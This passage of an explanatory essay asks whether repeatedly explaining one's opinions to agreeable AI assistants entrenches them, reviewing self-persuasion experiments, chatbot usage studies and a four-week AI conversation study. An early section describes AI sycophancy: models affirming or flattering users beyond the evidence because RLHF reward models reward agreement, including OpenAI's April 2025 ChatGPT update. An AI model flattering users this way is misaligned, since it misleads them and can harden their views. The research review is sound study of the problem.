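# Self-persuasion through explaining one's views to an agreeable AI

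## The question, and the argument that explaining a view to an AI entrenches it

People sometimes explain their opinions to AI assistants, which tend to agree with them. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how arguing for a position changes the arguer's own beliefs. They call the result self-persuasion, meaning attitude change caused by what a person says, writes or thinks rather than by what others tell them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to show what happens when the listener is an agreeable machine. The question is whether repeatedly explaining one's views to such a listener makes them more extreme, more certain or harder to change, and if so, what causes the change.

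Suppose a tenant's city is debating a cap on rent increases. The tenant rates their support for the cap at 65 on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour), and their certainty about that answer at 60 on a second scale. Over the next month, the tenant explains the view to an assistant several times, including once after a letter from the landlord and once before dinner with a sister who lets out a flat. The tenant then fills in both scales again.

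The 65 measures an attitude, a person's evaluation of something. Its extremity is its distance from the midpoint of the scale, here 15 points, so a tenant who ends the month at 75 has become more extreme and one who ends it at 55 more moderate. Certainty is how sure the tenant is of the attitude. It divides into clarity (knowing what one thinks) and correctness (thinking it right), and putting a half-formed opinion into sentences could easily raise clarity without raising correctness. Entrenchment means a rise in extremity, in certainty, or in resistance to opposing evidence. Resistance may not show in the ratings until the tenant meets such evidence. For example, an article about landlords selling up might have moved the tenant from 65 to 55 at the start of the month, but only from 65 to 63 at the end.

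Entrenchment is not in itself a mistake. The tenant may have had good reasons from the start and been too unsure of them, in which case a rise in certainty from 60 to 70 is an improvement. The worry is that certainty can rise when the reasons have not improved.

### Why assistants agree

An affirmation is a reply that approves of the speaker's view, whether or not it adds supporting facts. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the evidence warrants. If the tenant correctly writes that local rents have risen faster than local wages, an assistant that agrees is affirming without being sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to what they call social sycophancy, where the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image without necessarily endorsing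 any particular claim.

The tendency comes at least partly from training. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then show people pairs of replies to the same message, ask which is better, fit a second model (the reward model) to those choices, and adjust the assistant until its replies score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People like replies that take their side. Sharma and colleagues, whose work *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises, found that raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. A reward model fitted to such choices rewards agreement as well as quality, and further training can turn a slight preference into a habit. OpenAI reported a similar problem with a ChatGPT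 update from April 2025. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It is less clear how a mild preference among raters becomes a strong one in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that earlier work often left open whether the amplification comes from the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or some interaction of the two.

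### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting entrenchment goes like this:

1. People put their views to assistants often, and in their own words.
2. Producing reasons for a view one already holds strengthens it.
3. A listener who seems to share the view strengthens it further.
4. People hear assistants as listeners of that kind.
5. The gains add up over repeated conversations.

If all five are true, people who keep explaining their views to assistants will become entrenched in them.

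The premises matter in different ways. If premise 1 is false, the argument might still be right about the tenant but would describe few other people. If premise 2 is false, the tenant's own words play no part, and the argument becomes a theory about flattery. Premises 3 and 4 go together, since premise 3 concerns listeners in general (psychologists speak of shared reality, the sense of seeing something the same way as another person) and premise 4 extends it to machines. Premise 5 is needed for a laboratory effect to become something a person's friends might notice. A two-point gain on a 100-point scale is hard to see in one person's answers. Ten such gains would take the tenant's certainty from 60 to 80, but only if the tenth conversation adds as much as the first and nothing wears off in between.

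The argument's most obvious gap is that it leaves out the facts the assistant supplies. An assistant that answered every message with favourable statistics could entrench the tenant's view even if premises 2, 3 and 4 were all false. Imagining four versions of the same month helps show which cause is at work.

| Version | What the tenant gets back | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Nothing; the tenant writes the reasons down | The tenant's own words, compared with not writing at all |
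| "I see" | An assistant that answers only "I see" | Somebody, or something, to address |
| "Strong case" | An assistant that answers "you make a strong case" | Affirmation without facts |
| Three facts | An assistant that agrees and adds three supporting facts | One-sided evidence: information, true or false, selected because it supports what the user already believes |

If enough tenants were randomly assigned to the different versions, subtraction would separate most of the effects. Suppose certainty rose by 3 points with the notebook, 3 with "I see", 5 with "strong case" and 11 with the three facts (the numbers are invented). The tenants' own words would then account for 3 points, the presence of a listener for none, approval for 2 and the facts for 6. The 3 points for the notebook would still need to be compared with the change among tenants who wrote nothing, because a month of news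 about rents might have changed everyone's certainty. Experiments with chatbots use a no-chat control group for the same purpose, which answers the same questions without talking to an AI.

The subtraction is imperfect. People may write more, or differently, when something answers them, so the tenant's own words might differ between versions. "I see" could also sound like assent to one tenant and boredom to another. Still, experimenters have begun to make roughly this kind of comparison. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a study by Rathje and colleagues that measured extremity and certainty separately and included some agreeing chatbots that supplied facts and others that did not.

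Two other processes could produce the same ratings at the end of the month. One is ordinary persuasion by the AI. The assistant mentions that a cap would let families stay near their children's school, which the tenant had never thought of, and the tenant's support rises. The other is selective exposure, the habit of seeking out agreeable sources. The tenant discusses the subject with the assistant but not with the sister, because she will object, and so keeps hearing only one side. Selective exposure also makes any simple comparison between people who chat a lot about their opinions and people who don't unreliable, since those who are already certain may be more likely to seek agreement. Random assignment solves this problem.

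Persuasion and self-persuasion are harder to tell apart. Suppose the tenant gets the point about schools from the assistant on Monday and writes it back in different words on Friday. By the definition above, any effect of Friday's message is self-persuasion. But the point is not a self-generated argument, meaning a reason the tenant thought of unaided. Such cases are probably common in real conversations.

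### How often people put their views to assistants, and at what length

Premise 1 is the easiest of the five to check, because several groups have counted what people write to assistants. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis of 1.5 million conversations, sorted messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). Expressing covered messages that were neither questions nor tasks, usually personal reflection, exploration and play. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing more narrowly, as voicing views or feelings without seeking information or action. The 11% is an inaccurate measure for this premise because it includes play, which has nothing to do with entrenchment, and leaves out messages that state a view and then ask something, such as "I think the cap is fair, but would it hurt small landlords?"

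That mixed kind of message looks common. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, expressive conversations grew from a few percent of the total to about a fifth. New users don't explain all of that growth, because among 449 people with long enough histories, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. One of the two researchers then read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. A user in India, for instance, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. This is the best evidence for premise 1, but much of it concerns people describing a situation rather than arguing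 for a view, and crowdworkers are not typical users.

Other counts of personal use are lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people ask what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of Claude conversations, excluding questions that seek opinions in general terms. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a survey of US adults, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 42% said they use them to search for information. Among adults under 30, the figure for emotional support is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that more than 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work but that self-expression was still a relatively small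 share, so work use does not explain the low numbers.

Opinions on public questions, like the tenant's, are rarer still. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified the user messages in 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics, broadly defined, came up in 3.9% of the conversations. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation and 9.4% offered opinion or argument. When Zu's figures for the three collections are combined, fewer than one conversation in 200 contains an explicit political stance. These collections are not a sample of all users. In the largest, people knew that researchers would collect and release what they wrote, which might make a tenant with a grievance hold back. Stance-taking also depends on events. Among US users, it rose after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election,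 and a city about to vote on a rent cap might see a similar rise.

The second half of premise 1, "in their own words", is less well supported than the first. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who turn to generative AI for emotional support at least weekly, and who are probably among its most expressive users. Across 75 of their chats, the average user message had 38 words and the average AI message 266, so if the two sides took equal turns, the users wrote about an eighth of the text. Only two participants wrote nearly as much as the AI did. One cluster of participants sent a few long, journal-like messages, and premise 2 fits them best. Many conversations are also short. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that over 60% of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection, and over 67% in another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, consist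 of one message and one reply. The study's own 1,058 paid participants, who brought tasks of their choosing to one of 20 models, had longer conversations (a median of 8 turns), and 57% of the users' turns built on the task already under way. A tenant who asks in one line whether a rent cap would work has given no reasons for one, and so cannot be persuaded by reasons of their own. A short question with a long answer is much more like the three-facts version than the notebook.

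Regular users talk to assistants often enough for any gains to accumulate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people selected for regular use. They averaged 461 conversations each over about 714 days, or four to five a week, and increasingly treated the system as a companion. But premise 5 depends on people coming back to the same opinion, as the tenant does, and conversation counts don't show whether anyone did.

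So premise 1 is true only of a minority of users, who write at some length about what they think. That minority could still be large in absolute terms. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to the OpenAI figure that Zu cites, and 11% of that is roughly two billion expressive messages.

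## Arguing for a view and coming to believe it more

Premise 2 was that giving reasons for a view one already holds strengthens one's belief in it. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that self-generated arguments, the reasons people think of unaided, change minds. But most of it comes from counter-attitudinal experiments, in which people argue against their own view. The tenant who writes to an assistant in favour of a rent cap is arguing pro-attitudinally, for their own view, and it isn't obvious that those results apply.

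### Improvising a speech

In an experiment that much of the later work builds on, Janis and King (1954) had people argue aloud for a conclusion about the future, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, while a comparison group took no active part. The speakers moved further towards the estimate they had argued for and reported more confidence in it, according to the summary in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). King and Janis (1956) then compared improvising a speech with reading one aloud, and the improvisers changed more. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, concluded from the two studies that people who have to improvise a speech for a position they reject move towards it. Readers and improvisers argue for the same conclusion equally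 publicly, but improvisers also have to find the words and some of the reasons.

Greenwald and Albert (1968) found that people rated arguments they had improvised above arguments that other people had produced. This may simply be because people are good at finding arguments that suit them. A later experiment by Trouche and colleagues suggests that people also favor an argument because it is theirs. When the researchers disguised participants' own arguments as someone else's, participants readily saw flaws in reasons they had been willing to give, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported. The result is harder to interpret because about half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*.

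Improvising an argument does not always change attitudes more than passive exposure does. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, had people improvise a speech in one experiment and a letter in another, and neither changed attitudes more than the passive conditions did. In *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, improvising had a larger effect than passive exposure only on an issue of high importance. Elliot Aronson's review, *The Power of Self-Persuasion* (1999), however, argued that self-persuasion has larger and longer-lasting effects on important attitudes than direct persuasion does, because people notice when somebody else is trying to persuade them, whereas reasons they think of themselves seem to come from within. The review relies heavily on experiments about cognitive dissonance, so its conclusion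 depends on how sound those experiments are.

### How producing reasons could change a mind

*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists five explanations psychologists had proposed for the effect, and Daryl Bem had offered another a few years earlier. Four of the six matter most here. As an example, suppose the tenant spends ten minutes writing down why a rent cap is fair.

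The tenant begins by searching memory for reasons. They have material on both sides, such as a neighbour who had to move away and an article about landlords selling up, but the task calls only for reasons to support the cap. Ten minutes later the tenant has five reasons for the cap and none against, and takes this as a fair picture of the case. This is biased search (called biased scanning in the early literature). The tenant's mistake is failing to discount the result of a search that covered only one side. Wolfe and Britt, in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, asked 86 people to argue for or against the side they preferred, and found that instructions to research both sides significantly increased the use of opposing information. People's notes predicted how one-sided their essays were, but their search patterns did not. They may have come across opposing points and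 not written them down.

People also recall information more easily if they have generated or retrieved it before, as Soares (2017) notes. If someone asks the tenant about the cap a week after the writing, the five reasons come to mind first. Conlon found that rehearsing some experiences distorts later beliefs as well as later recall, and that people don't take this into account when choosing what to rehearse. *Attitude and Selective Learning* (Greenwald and Sakumura, 1967) reports three experiments in which people's attitudes to American involvement in the Vietnam War did not affect how well they learned propaganda about it. If that is right, the tenant remembers the reasons better because of having produced them, not because of agreeing with them.

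Bem proposed that people often work out what they think as an onlooker would, by watching what they do. The tenant notices having written 300 words about rent caps without anyone asking, and concludes that they must feel strongly about the subject. This explanation doesn't require the tenant's reasons to be good. People may also treat how easily the words came as evidence of what they think. In *Helping made easy*, an experiment on self-persuasion, people who found it easy to think of arguments for helping had stronger intentions to help.

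The remaining explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two inconsistent thoughts. Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that a dull task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than an unpaid group did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. Because $1, unlike $20, wasn't a good enough reason to lie, the people who took it could feel better by deciding that the task had been fairly interesting.

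Unlike the other three, dissonance requires a conflict, and a tenant who supports the cap and writes in favour of it has none to resolve. This matters for premise 2 because, if dissonance produced most of the classic results, they would provide almost no evidence about people who explain their own views to an assistant.

### Writing the essay and feeling free to refuse

Later dissonance researchers gave people a choice instead of a payment. They reasoned that someone ordered to write an essay can blame the order, whereas someone who agreed freely has to deal with the conflict some other way, usually by changing their mind. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper reported a very large effect of this kind (d = 2.40, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), with ten people in each group.

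Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. At nearly all the universities, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to type three short paragraphs in favour of it, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter simply told some of them to begin, and reminded others that whether to write was completely up to them. Another group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university might look into.

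Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse (6.5 against 4.4 on a 9-point scale), but it made no difference to what they thought of the fees (d = −0.03). Students who freely wrote in favour of higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). Most laboratories had also measured attitudes a week or more beforehand. Support for higher fees had risen by 1.00 point among the essay writers who had a choice, 0.97 among those who didn't, and 0.47 among the students who wrote about other policies, so writing the essay added about half a point. The essay writers had started at about 1.6 on a 9-point scale and finished at about 2.6, still firmly against higher fees.

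Discomfort did not explain the change either. Students who argued for higher fees reported feeling more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. But among those who had a choice, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to higher fees, the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts. Vaidis and colleagues still think that inconsistency may play a part, and they object that Bem's account does not explain the conflict people reported. That objection seems weak, since a student could feel uncomfortable and still draw conclusions from their own essay. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out the simplest explanation, that the students changed their views because they had spent a few minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees.

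This supports premise 2 because the effect came from producing the arguments, which the tenant also does. It did not depend on the feeling of having freely gone against one's own opinion, which the tenant never has. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing from that of thinking, because the comparison group spent those minutes on other subjects.

### Arguing for the view one already holds

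A student who has to defend higher fees has probably never looked for reasons to raise them, so even a short search will turn up something new. A tenant who rates their support for a rent cap at 65 on an attitude scale has been through the case for it before. Searching again may produce only the reasons already behind that rating, which would give the tenant no new reason to change it.

Greenwald asked students whether they preferred a general or a specialised college education and told them which side they would have to write an essay for. They then judged ten short arguments as valid or invalid and gave their opinions again, but never wrote the essay. He later added a control group that did the same without expecting to write anything. The table shows how far apart the opinions of students who had begun on opposite sides still were at the end.

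| What students expected to do | Distance in judging the arguments (index from −10 to 10) | Distance in final opinion (scale from 0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for their own side | 7.95 | 7.22 |
| No essay | 5.44 | 5.76 |
| Argue for the other side | 1.70 | 3.05 |

Students who expected to argue for the other side became nearly even-handed, and their opinions shifted without their writing anything. Some of the classic effect may therefore come from briefly treating the opposing case fairly, which people preparing to argue their own side don't do. They may even become more partisan than usual. Students who expected to defend their own side judged the arguments more one-sidedly than the control group did, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.09 on a one-tailed test). If the difference is real, the tenant mainly risks the third kind of entrenchment, resistance. An article about landlords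 selling up would seem weaker to someone about to defend the cap.

Other experiments deal with people's existing leanings more directly. In the 1970s Abraham Tesser found that simply thinking about something, with no new information, tends to push people's attitudes further in the direction they already leaned. He called this the effect of mere thought. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Clarkson, Tormala and Leone in which people who had up to 300 seconds to think about something became both more extreme and more confident in their attitudes than people who had 60. These results suggest that the tenant might become more convinced over the month even without writing anything in the notebook.

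Explaining why a claim would be true has a similar effect. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones, and later told them the cases were invented. Many people still believed in the link, especially if they had written an explanation of why it would hold. Koehler (1991) reviewed such studies and concluded that explaining a claim, or imagining it to be true, raises confidence in it. To explain a claim, a person has to assume for a moment that it is true, and then keeps interpreting the evidence as if it were. Explaining how a policy would work, rather than why it is right, can have the opposite effect. The firefighter study is limited here because few people have a prior opinion about risk-taking firefighters.

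Strandberg and colleagues got round this by tricking people about their own opinions. In the first of two experiments, 140 people at Lund University marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the state should take over running schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had secretly moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out their supposed position, while the others also had to explain why they held it.

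Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the statements again, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. The shift was still present a week later, and a second experiment with 232 people found the same. This is good evidence for premise 2, because participants were defending what they took to be their own opinions and were assigned at random to give reasons or not. The evidence is imperfect because the view they defended was the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Like the students writing about fees, they had new reasons to find and their attitudes had plenty of room to change, so the tenant's gain would probably be smaller.

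### Debaters who argue whichever side they draw

The most thorough test outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. In each round, the organisers announce a motion, such as "This House regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement", and randomly assign teams to argue for or against it. Teams get 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research, and then debate for about an hour. The debaters answered surveys at the start of the competition, after preparing but before the debate began, and as soon as it ended.

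Schwardmann and colleagues measured three things. For factual beliefs, they asked debaters how likely it was that statements helpful to one side were true. One such statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. For confidence, they asked how likely it was that teams on the proposition side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. They excluded the debater's own debate so that pride in their own speaking would not affect the answer. For attitudes, they had debaters divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause was connected with the motion.

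Debaters had the best chance of winning a cash prize if they answered the factual and confidence questions honestly. A debater who gave a probability of r per cent won the prize with a chance of 1 − (R − r/100)², where R is 1 if the statement turned out to be true and 0 if it didn't. For example, a debater who privately thought a statement 70% likely would have a 79% chance of the prize if they answered 70, but a 75% chance if they exaggerated to 90.

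Before the draw, the two sides had the same beliefs. The table shows how far apart their beliefs were afterwards. A positive number means that each side leaned towards the position it had drawn.

| Measure | Gap after preparing, before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (percentage points) | 5.9 (6.9 online) | 7.9 (online only) |
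| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gaps in beliefs and confidence before the debate were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The donation gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero before the debate and only just distinguishable afterwards. Each gap combines the movement of both sides. If they moved equally, as Schwardmann and colleagues conclude from the answers of neutral adjudicators, each side's factual beliefs shifted by three to four points. The average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, so laboratory results probably exaggerate the effect outside the laboratory. The shifts also varied greatly by topic. For factual beliefs, they ranged from 0.83 standard deviations for a motion about hiring private military companies to −0.28, the wrong direction, for one about seizing empty homes in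 a housing shortage. Estimates for single motions are noisy, however.

The debaters' rise in certainty wasn't an improvement here, because the result of a random draw is no evidence about the Schengen Area. Being more certain also reduced their chance of winning the prize at the online competitions, which was about 65%, compared with 69% for adjudicators answering the same questions. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence. People in the debating world knew about the problem, since adjudicators predicted the average shift in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the shift in factual beliefs.

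The debaters' own arguments explain part of the effect. On average, they produced nearly one more argument for their side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, 44% of the shift in confidence and 58% of the small shift in donations. These percentages are rough because nobody randomly assigned the number of arguments, and debaters who were already coming to believe a position may have found reasons for it more easily. Still, they fit biased search, in which people collect mostly reasons for one side and then fail to allow for that imbalance.

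Hearing the other side for an hour did not undo this. Debaters could list more opposing arguments after the debate than before it (3.5 against 2.8), but the gaps between the two sides did not reliably shrink or grow. At the online competitions, four-fifths of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, however, fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many of them had been arguing against their own politics, so the debate reinforced their assigned side rather than their political leanings.

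The draw gave some debaters a position they already favoured and others one they disliked, and the gaps are averages across both groups. This also limits what the study can show about premise 2.

### Whether anyone has to be listening

Almost all of the debaters' shift appeared before anyone gave a speech. The American Economic Association's *Digging into an argument* (2022) describes the confidence gap as widening from 6 points to 8 over the debate, but only debaters at the online competitions answered that question afterwards, and their gap was already about 7 before the debate. The hour of live argument therefore added about one point, which could be chance.

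The debaters expected to face an audience within minutes, and they prepared with a teammate who had drawn the same side and had every reason to agree with them. Expecting to persuade others may be enough to strengthen a belief. Schwardmann and van der Weele ran an earlier laboratory experiment with 688 people, which they summarise in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). Telling people they could earn money by persuading others of how well they had done on an intelligence test raised their confidence in their own score by about six percentage points. But Tesser's participants had nobody to persuade, and the experimenter in Lund asked people why they held a view and then stayed out of the conversation. A listener doesn't seem to be necessary, but having someone to convince may strengthen the effect.

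Whether people persuade themselves more by trying to convince someone else or by trying to convince themselves depends on which side they are arguing. *Self-Generated Persuasion* (Briñol, McCaslin and Petty, 2012) compared the two across four studies. People arguing against their own view changed more when trying to convince themselves, while people arguing for their own view changed more when trying to convince someone else. Effort accounted for both results. People try harder when they expect persuasion to be difficult, and a person who already supports a rent cap doesn't expect to need much convincing.

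An agreeable assistant is, in a sense, somebody else, but it doesn't need convincing either. A tenant who realises this will probably put little effort into the message, so writing it should strengthen their view less than writing a letter to the sister who lets out a flat. The conversation just before dinner is an exception, because the tenant is using the assistant to prepare for an argument with the sister, much as the debaters used their 15 minutes, and so has good reason to make an effort.

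## Saying the same thing many times

Competitive debaters argue a motion once, but the tenant returns to the same opinion for a month. Premise 5 was that the gains from such conversations add up. One way they might add up is through repeated expression, which means stating the same attitude again, not necessarily with a new reason. An example is a tenant who writes "I support the cap, it's only fair" on four evenings. If the tenant thinks of a new reason each evening, that is self-persuasion by argument, and if the assistant endorses the cap four times, the tenant is hearing somebody else repeat a claim. Ordinary conversations mix all three, so psychologists have had to set up rather artificial conversations to separate them.

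### Repeating an opinion when nobody answers

Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, had people state their attitudes to various issues zero, one, three or six times on a survey, and then timed their answers to another question about each issue. The more often people had stated their view, the faster they answered, and the first statements made more difference than later ones. They found no effect on how extreme the attitudes were. Psychologists call the ease with which an attitude comes to mind its accessibility.

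Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suspected that the survey had missed an effect of repetition because its participants marked a numbered scale every time. Someone who remembers circling 7 out of 9 will probably circle a similar number again. Downing and colleagues therefore had 150 students give their views on issues such as nuclear power up to five times before a final rating on a 29-point scale. Half circled a number each time, and half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Repetition made the final ratings more extreme among students who had chosen between words, but not among those who had circled numbers. The difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.08), and having to choose a word may simply have pushed undecided students to one side.

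To rule that out, they let another 61 students speak freely. Issues appeared on a screen for nine seconds at a time, and the students said aloud how they felt about them, knowing that a neutral answer was fine. The table shows how far their later ratings were from the midpoint (the maximum is 14).

| Times the student had spoken about the issue | Average extremity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
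| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

The difference between not speaking and speaking five times is equivalent to about 4 points on the tenant's 100-point scale, and it appeared within minutes. Judges rated the students' later statements as slightly more extreme and less fully justified than their earlier ones, although both trends were marginal. A tenant who starts the month saying "I support the cap, though I worry about small landlords" might similarly end it saying "I support the cap".

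These results are hard to interpret because students who spoke about an issue five times also thought about it five times. Some of the effect may therefore be what Tesser found when people merely thought about something. Downing and colleagues suggest that thinking also involves repetition, since people who think about a subject are silently restating their view of it.

The other difficulty is the rating scale. In a third experiment, students named the colours of Chinese characters printed in shades between red and blue. They later remembered the colours as closer to pure red or pure blue if they had named them more often, although they had no opinion to become extreme about. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, followed this up using a numbered scale and a scale of colour shades. Repetition made people more confident in their colour judgments, but it made the judgments more extreme only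 on the numbered scale. People may have picked a more extreme number partly to express how sure they were. If they do the same with political opinions, some of the apparent rise in extremity is a rise in certainty.

### From ease to certainty

Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg (2003), in *From repetition to conviction*, had people express their attitudes either once or repeatedly. Repetition made the attitudes come to mind more easily and made people more committed to them, as measured by how certain they felt and how likely they thought they were to change their minds. It did not make the attitudes more important to them or more central to their values. A statistical analysis suggested that people judged their commitment partly by how easily the attitude came to mind.

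This is close to what the argument for entrenchment predicts. The tenant states their view easily the fifth time because they have already stated it four times, and they take the ease as a sign that they are sure. But ease seems to have more to do with clarity than with correctness, and a tenant who is clearer about what they think might still be quite willing to hear that they are wrong.

Repeating a view might also make people more resistant to opposing evidence. Descheemaeker and colleagues, in *Generalization of Attitude Accessibility*, cite earlier research in which more accessible attitudes were harder to change. But the link from repetition to resistance is inferred from two separate findings, that repetition makes attitudes more accessible and that more accessible attitudes tend to be harder to change, and the second could have other causes. Certainty doesn't always protect an attitude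 either. According to *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), it amplifies whatever effect the attitude mainly has. On that account, a tenant who became more certain of having mixed feelings might take the article about landlords selling up more seriously.

None of this shows that the effects of repetition outlast the session, and Downing and colleagues suspected that they fade. In their first two experiments, the students answered two rounds of timed questions at the end. They were faster on the issues they had repeated only in the first round of questions, though by the second they had answered at least once about every issue. But when people at Lund University gave reasons for opinions they took to be their own, the shift in their views was still there a week later. If the tenant's gains carry over from one week to the next, giving reasons is a more likely cause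 than repetition.

### Repeating an opinion to people who agree

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their views tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. The usual explanations are that members hear new arguments or learn that others agree with them. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, pointed out that members also repeatedly state their own views.

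To separate the effects of speaking and hearing, the researchers put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five issues. The students met in pairs for 15 short rounds, in which each student had 30 seconds to give their view on an issue named on a slip of paper while the other listened without commenting. The researchers designed the schedule so that how often a student spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

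In a second experiment, which was more like a normal conversation, 44 groups of three talked for 16 minutes. One member of each group had secret instructions either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. The table gives the average rise in extremity each time a person stated their view, first on the students' 29-point scale and then converted to the tenant's scale.

| Setting | Rise per statement (29-point scale) | Same rise on a 100-point scale |
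|---|---|---|
| Pairs, listener silent | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Group discussion, one member avoiding others' arguments | 0.14 (could be chance) | 0.5 |
| Group discussion, one member reusing others' arguments | 0.44 | 1.6 |

Ten statements would therefore move the tenant by between 3 and 16 points if the gains simply added up. The experiments can't confirm this, because the students in the first one spoke about an issue at most six times, all in a single session.

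The difference between the two kinds of group discussion was borderline significant (p < 0.10), and it became clearer when Brauer and colleagues left out one group whose members had almost nothing to say. They also measured how often people spoke in these discussions rather than controlling it, so people who were already coming to favor a view may have brought it up more. Still, their preferred explanation, that people see someone else's use of an argument as approval of it, is plausible. An assistant that restates the tenant's case before answering does something similar, provided that the tenant gives the assistant's opinion any weight.

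Hearing others' views more often made no reliable difference to students in either experiment. In the first, hearing from one more person seemed to matter (a rise of 0.21, p = 0.051), but hearing the same person again did not. If that also holds for AI assistants, a tenth endorsement from the same assistant may add little to the first.

### Four weeks of conversations with an AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recruited adults in Italy to have four weekly conversations with an AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout. The final dataset covers 770 people and 3,080 conversations, each with ten messages from the person and ten replies. The opening message had to contain at least 50 words. After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments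 and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that participants' convictions were largely stable. When they sorted the conviction ratings into five bands, most people stayed in the same band or moved to a neighbouring one. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less convinced.

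These results are weaker evidence against premise 5 than they might seem, because the models in Talk2AI were not agreeable listeners. The website secretly added an instruction to each participant's first message, asking the model to point out fallacies in their arguments. It also offered participants ready-made ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. The results are better evidence that convictions survive a month of criticism than that agreement over the same period wouldn't strengthen them.

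The measurements could also have missed the kind of gain that premise 5 describes. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so any jump during that conversation was not recorded. Some of the bands are about 30 points wide, so a person whose conviction rose two points a week would usually stay in the same band. People who were already at 100 could not rate themselves any higher. By the fourth week, some participants may also have been unsure whether "initial arguments" meant those from that day or from the first week.

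Talk2AI had no control group of people who didn't talk to an AI, so it can't show whether the conversations kept people's convictions stable or had no effect on them. The ratings were self-reported. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the 770 were those who completed everything, and people who found the conversations annoying or unsettling may have dropped out.

### How the assistant changes

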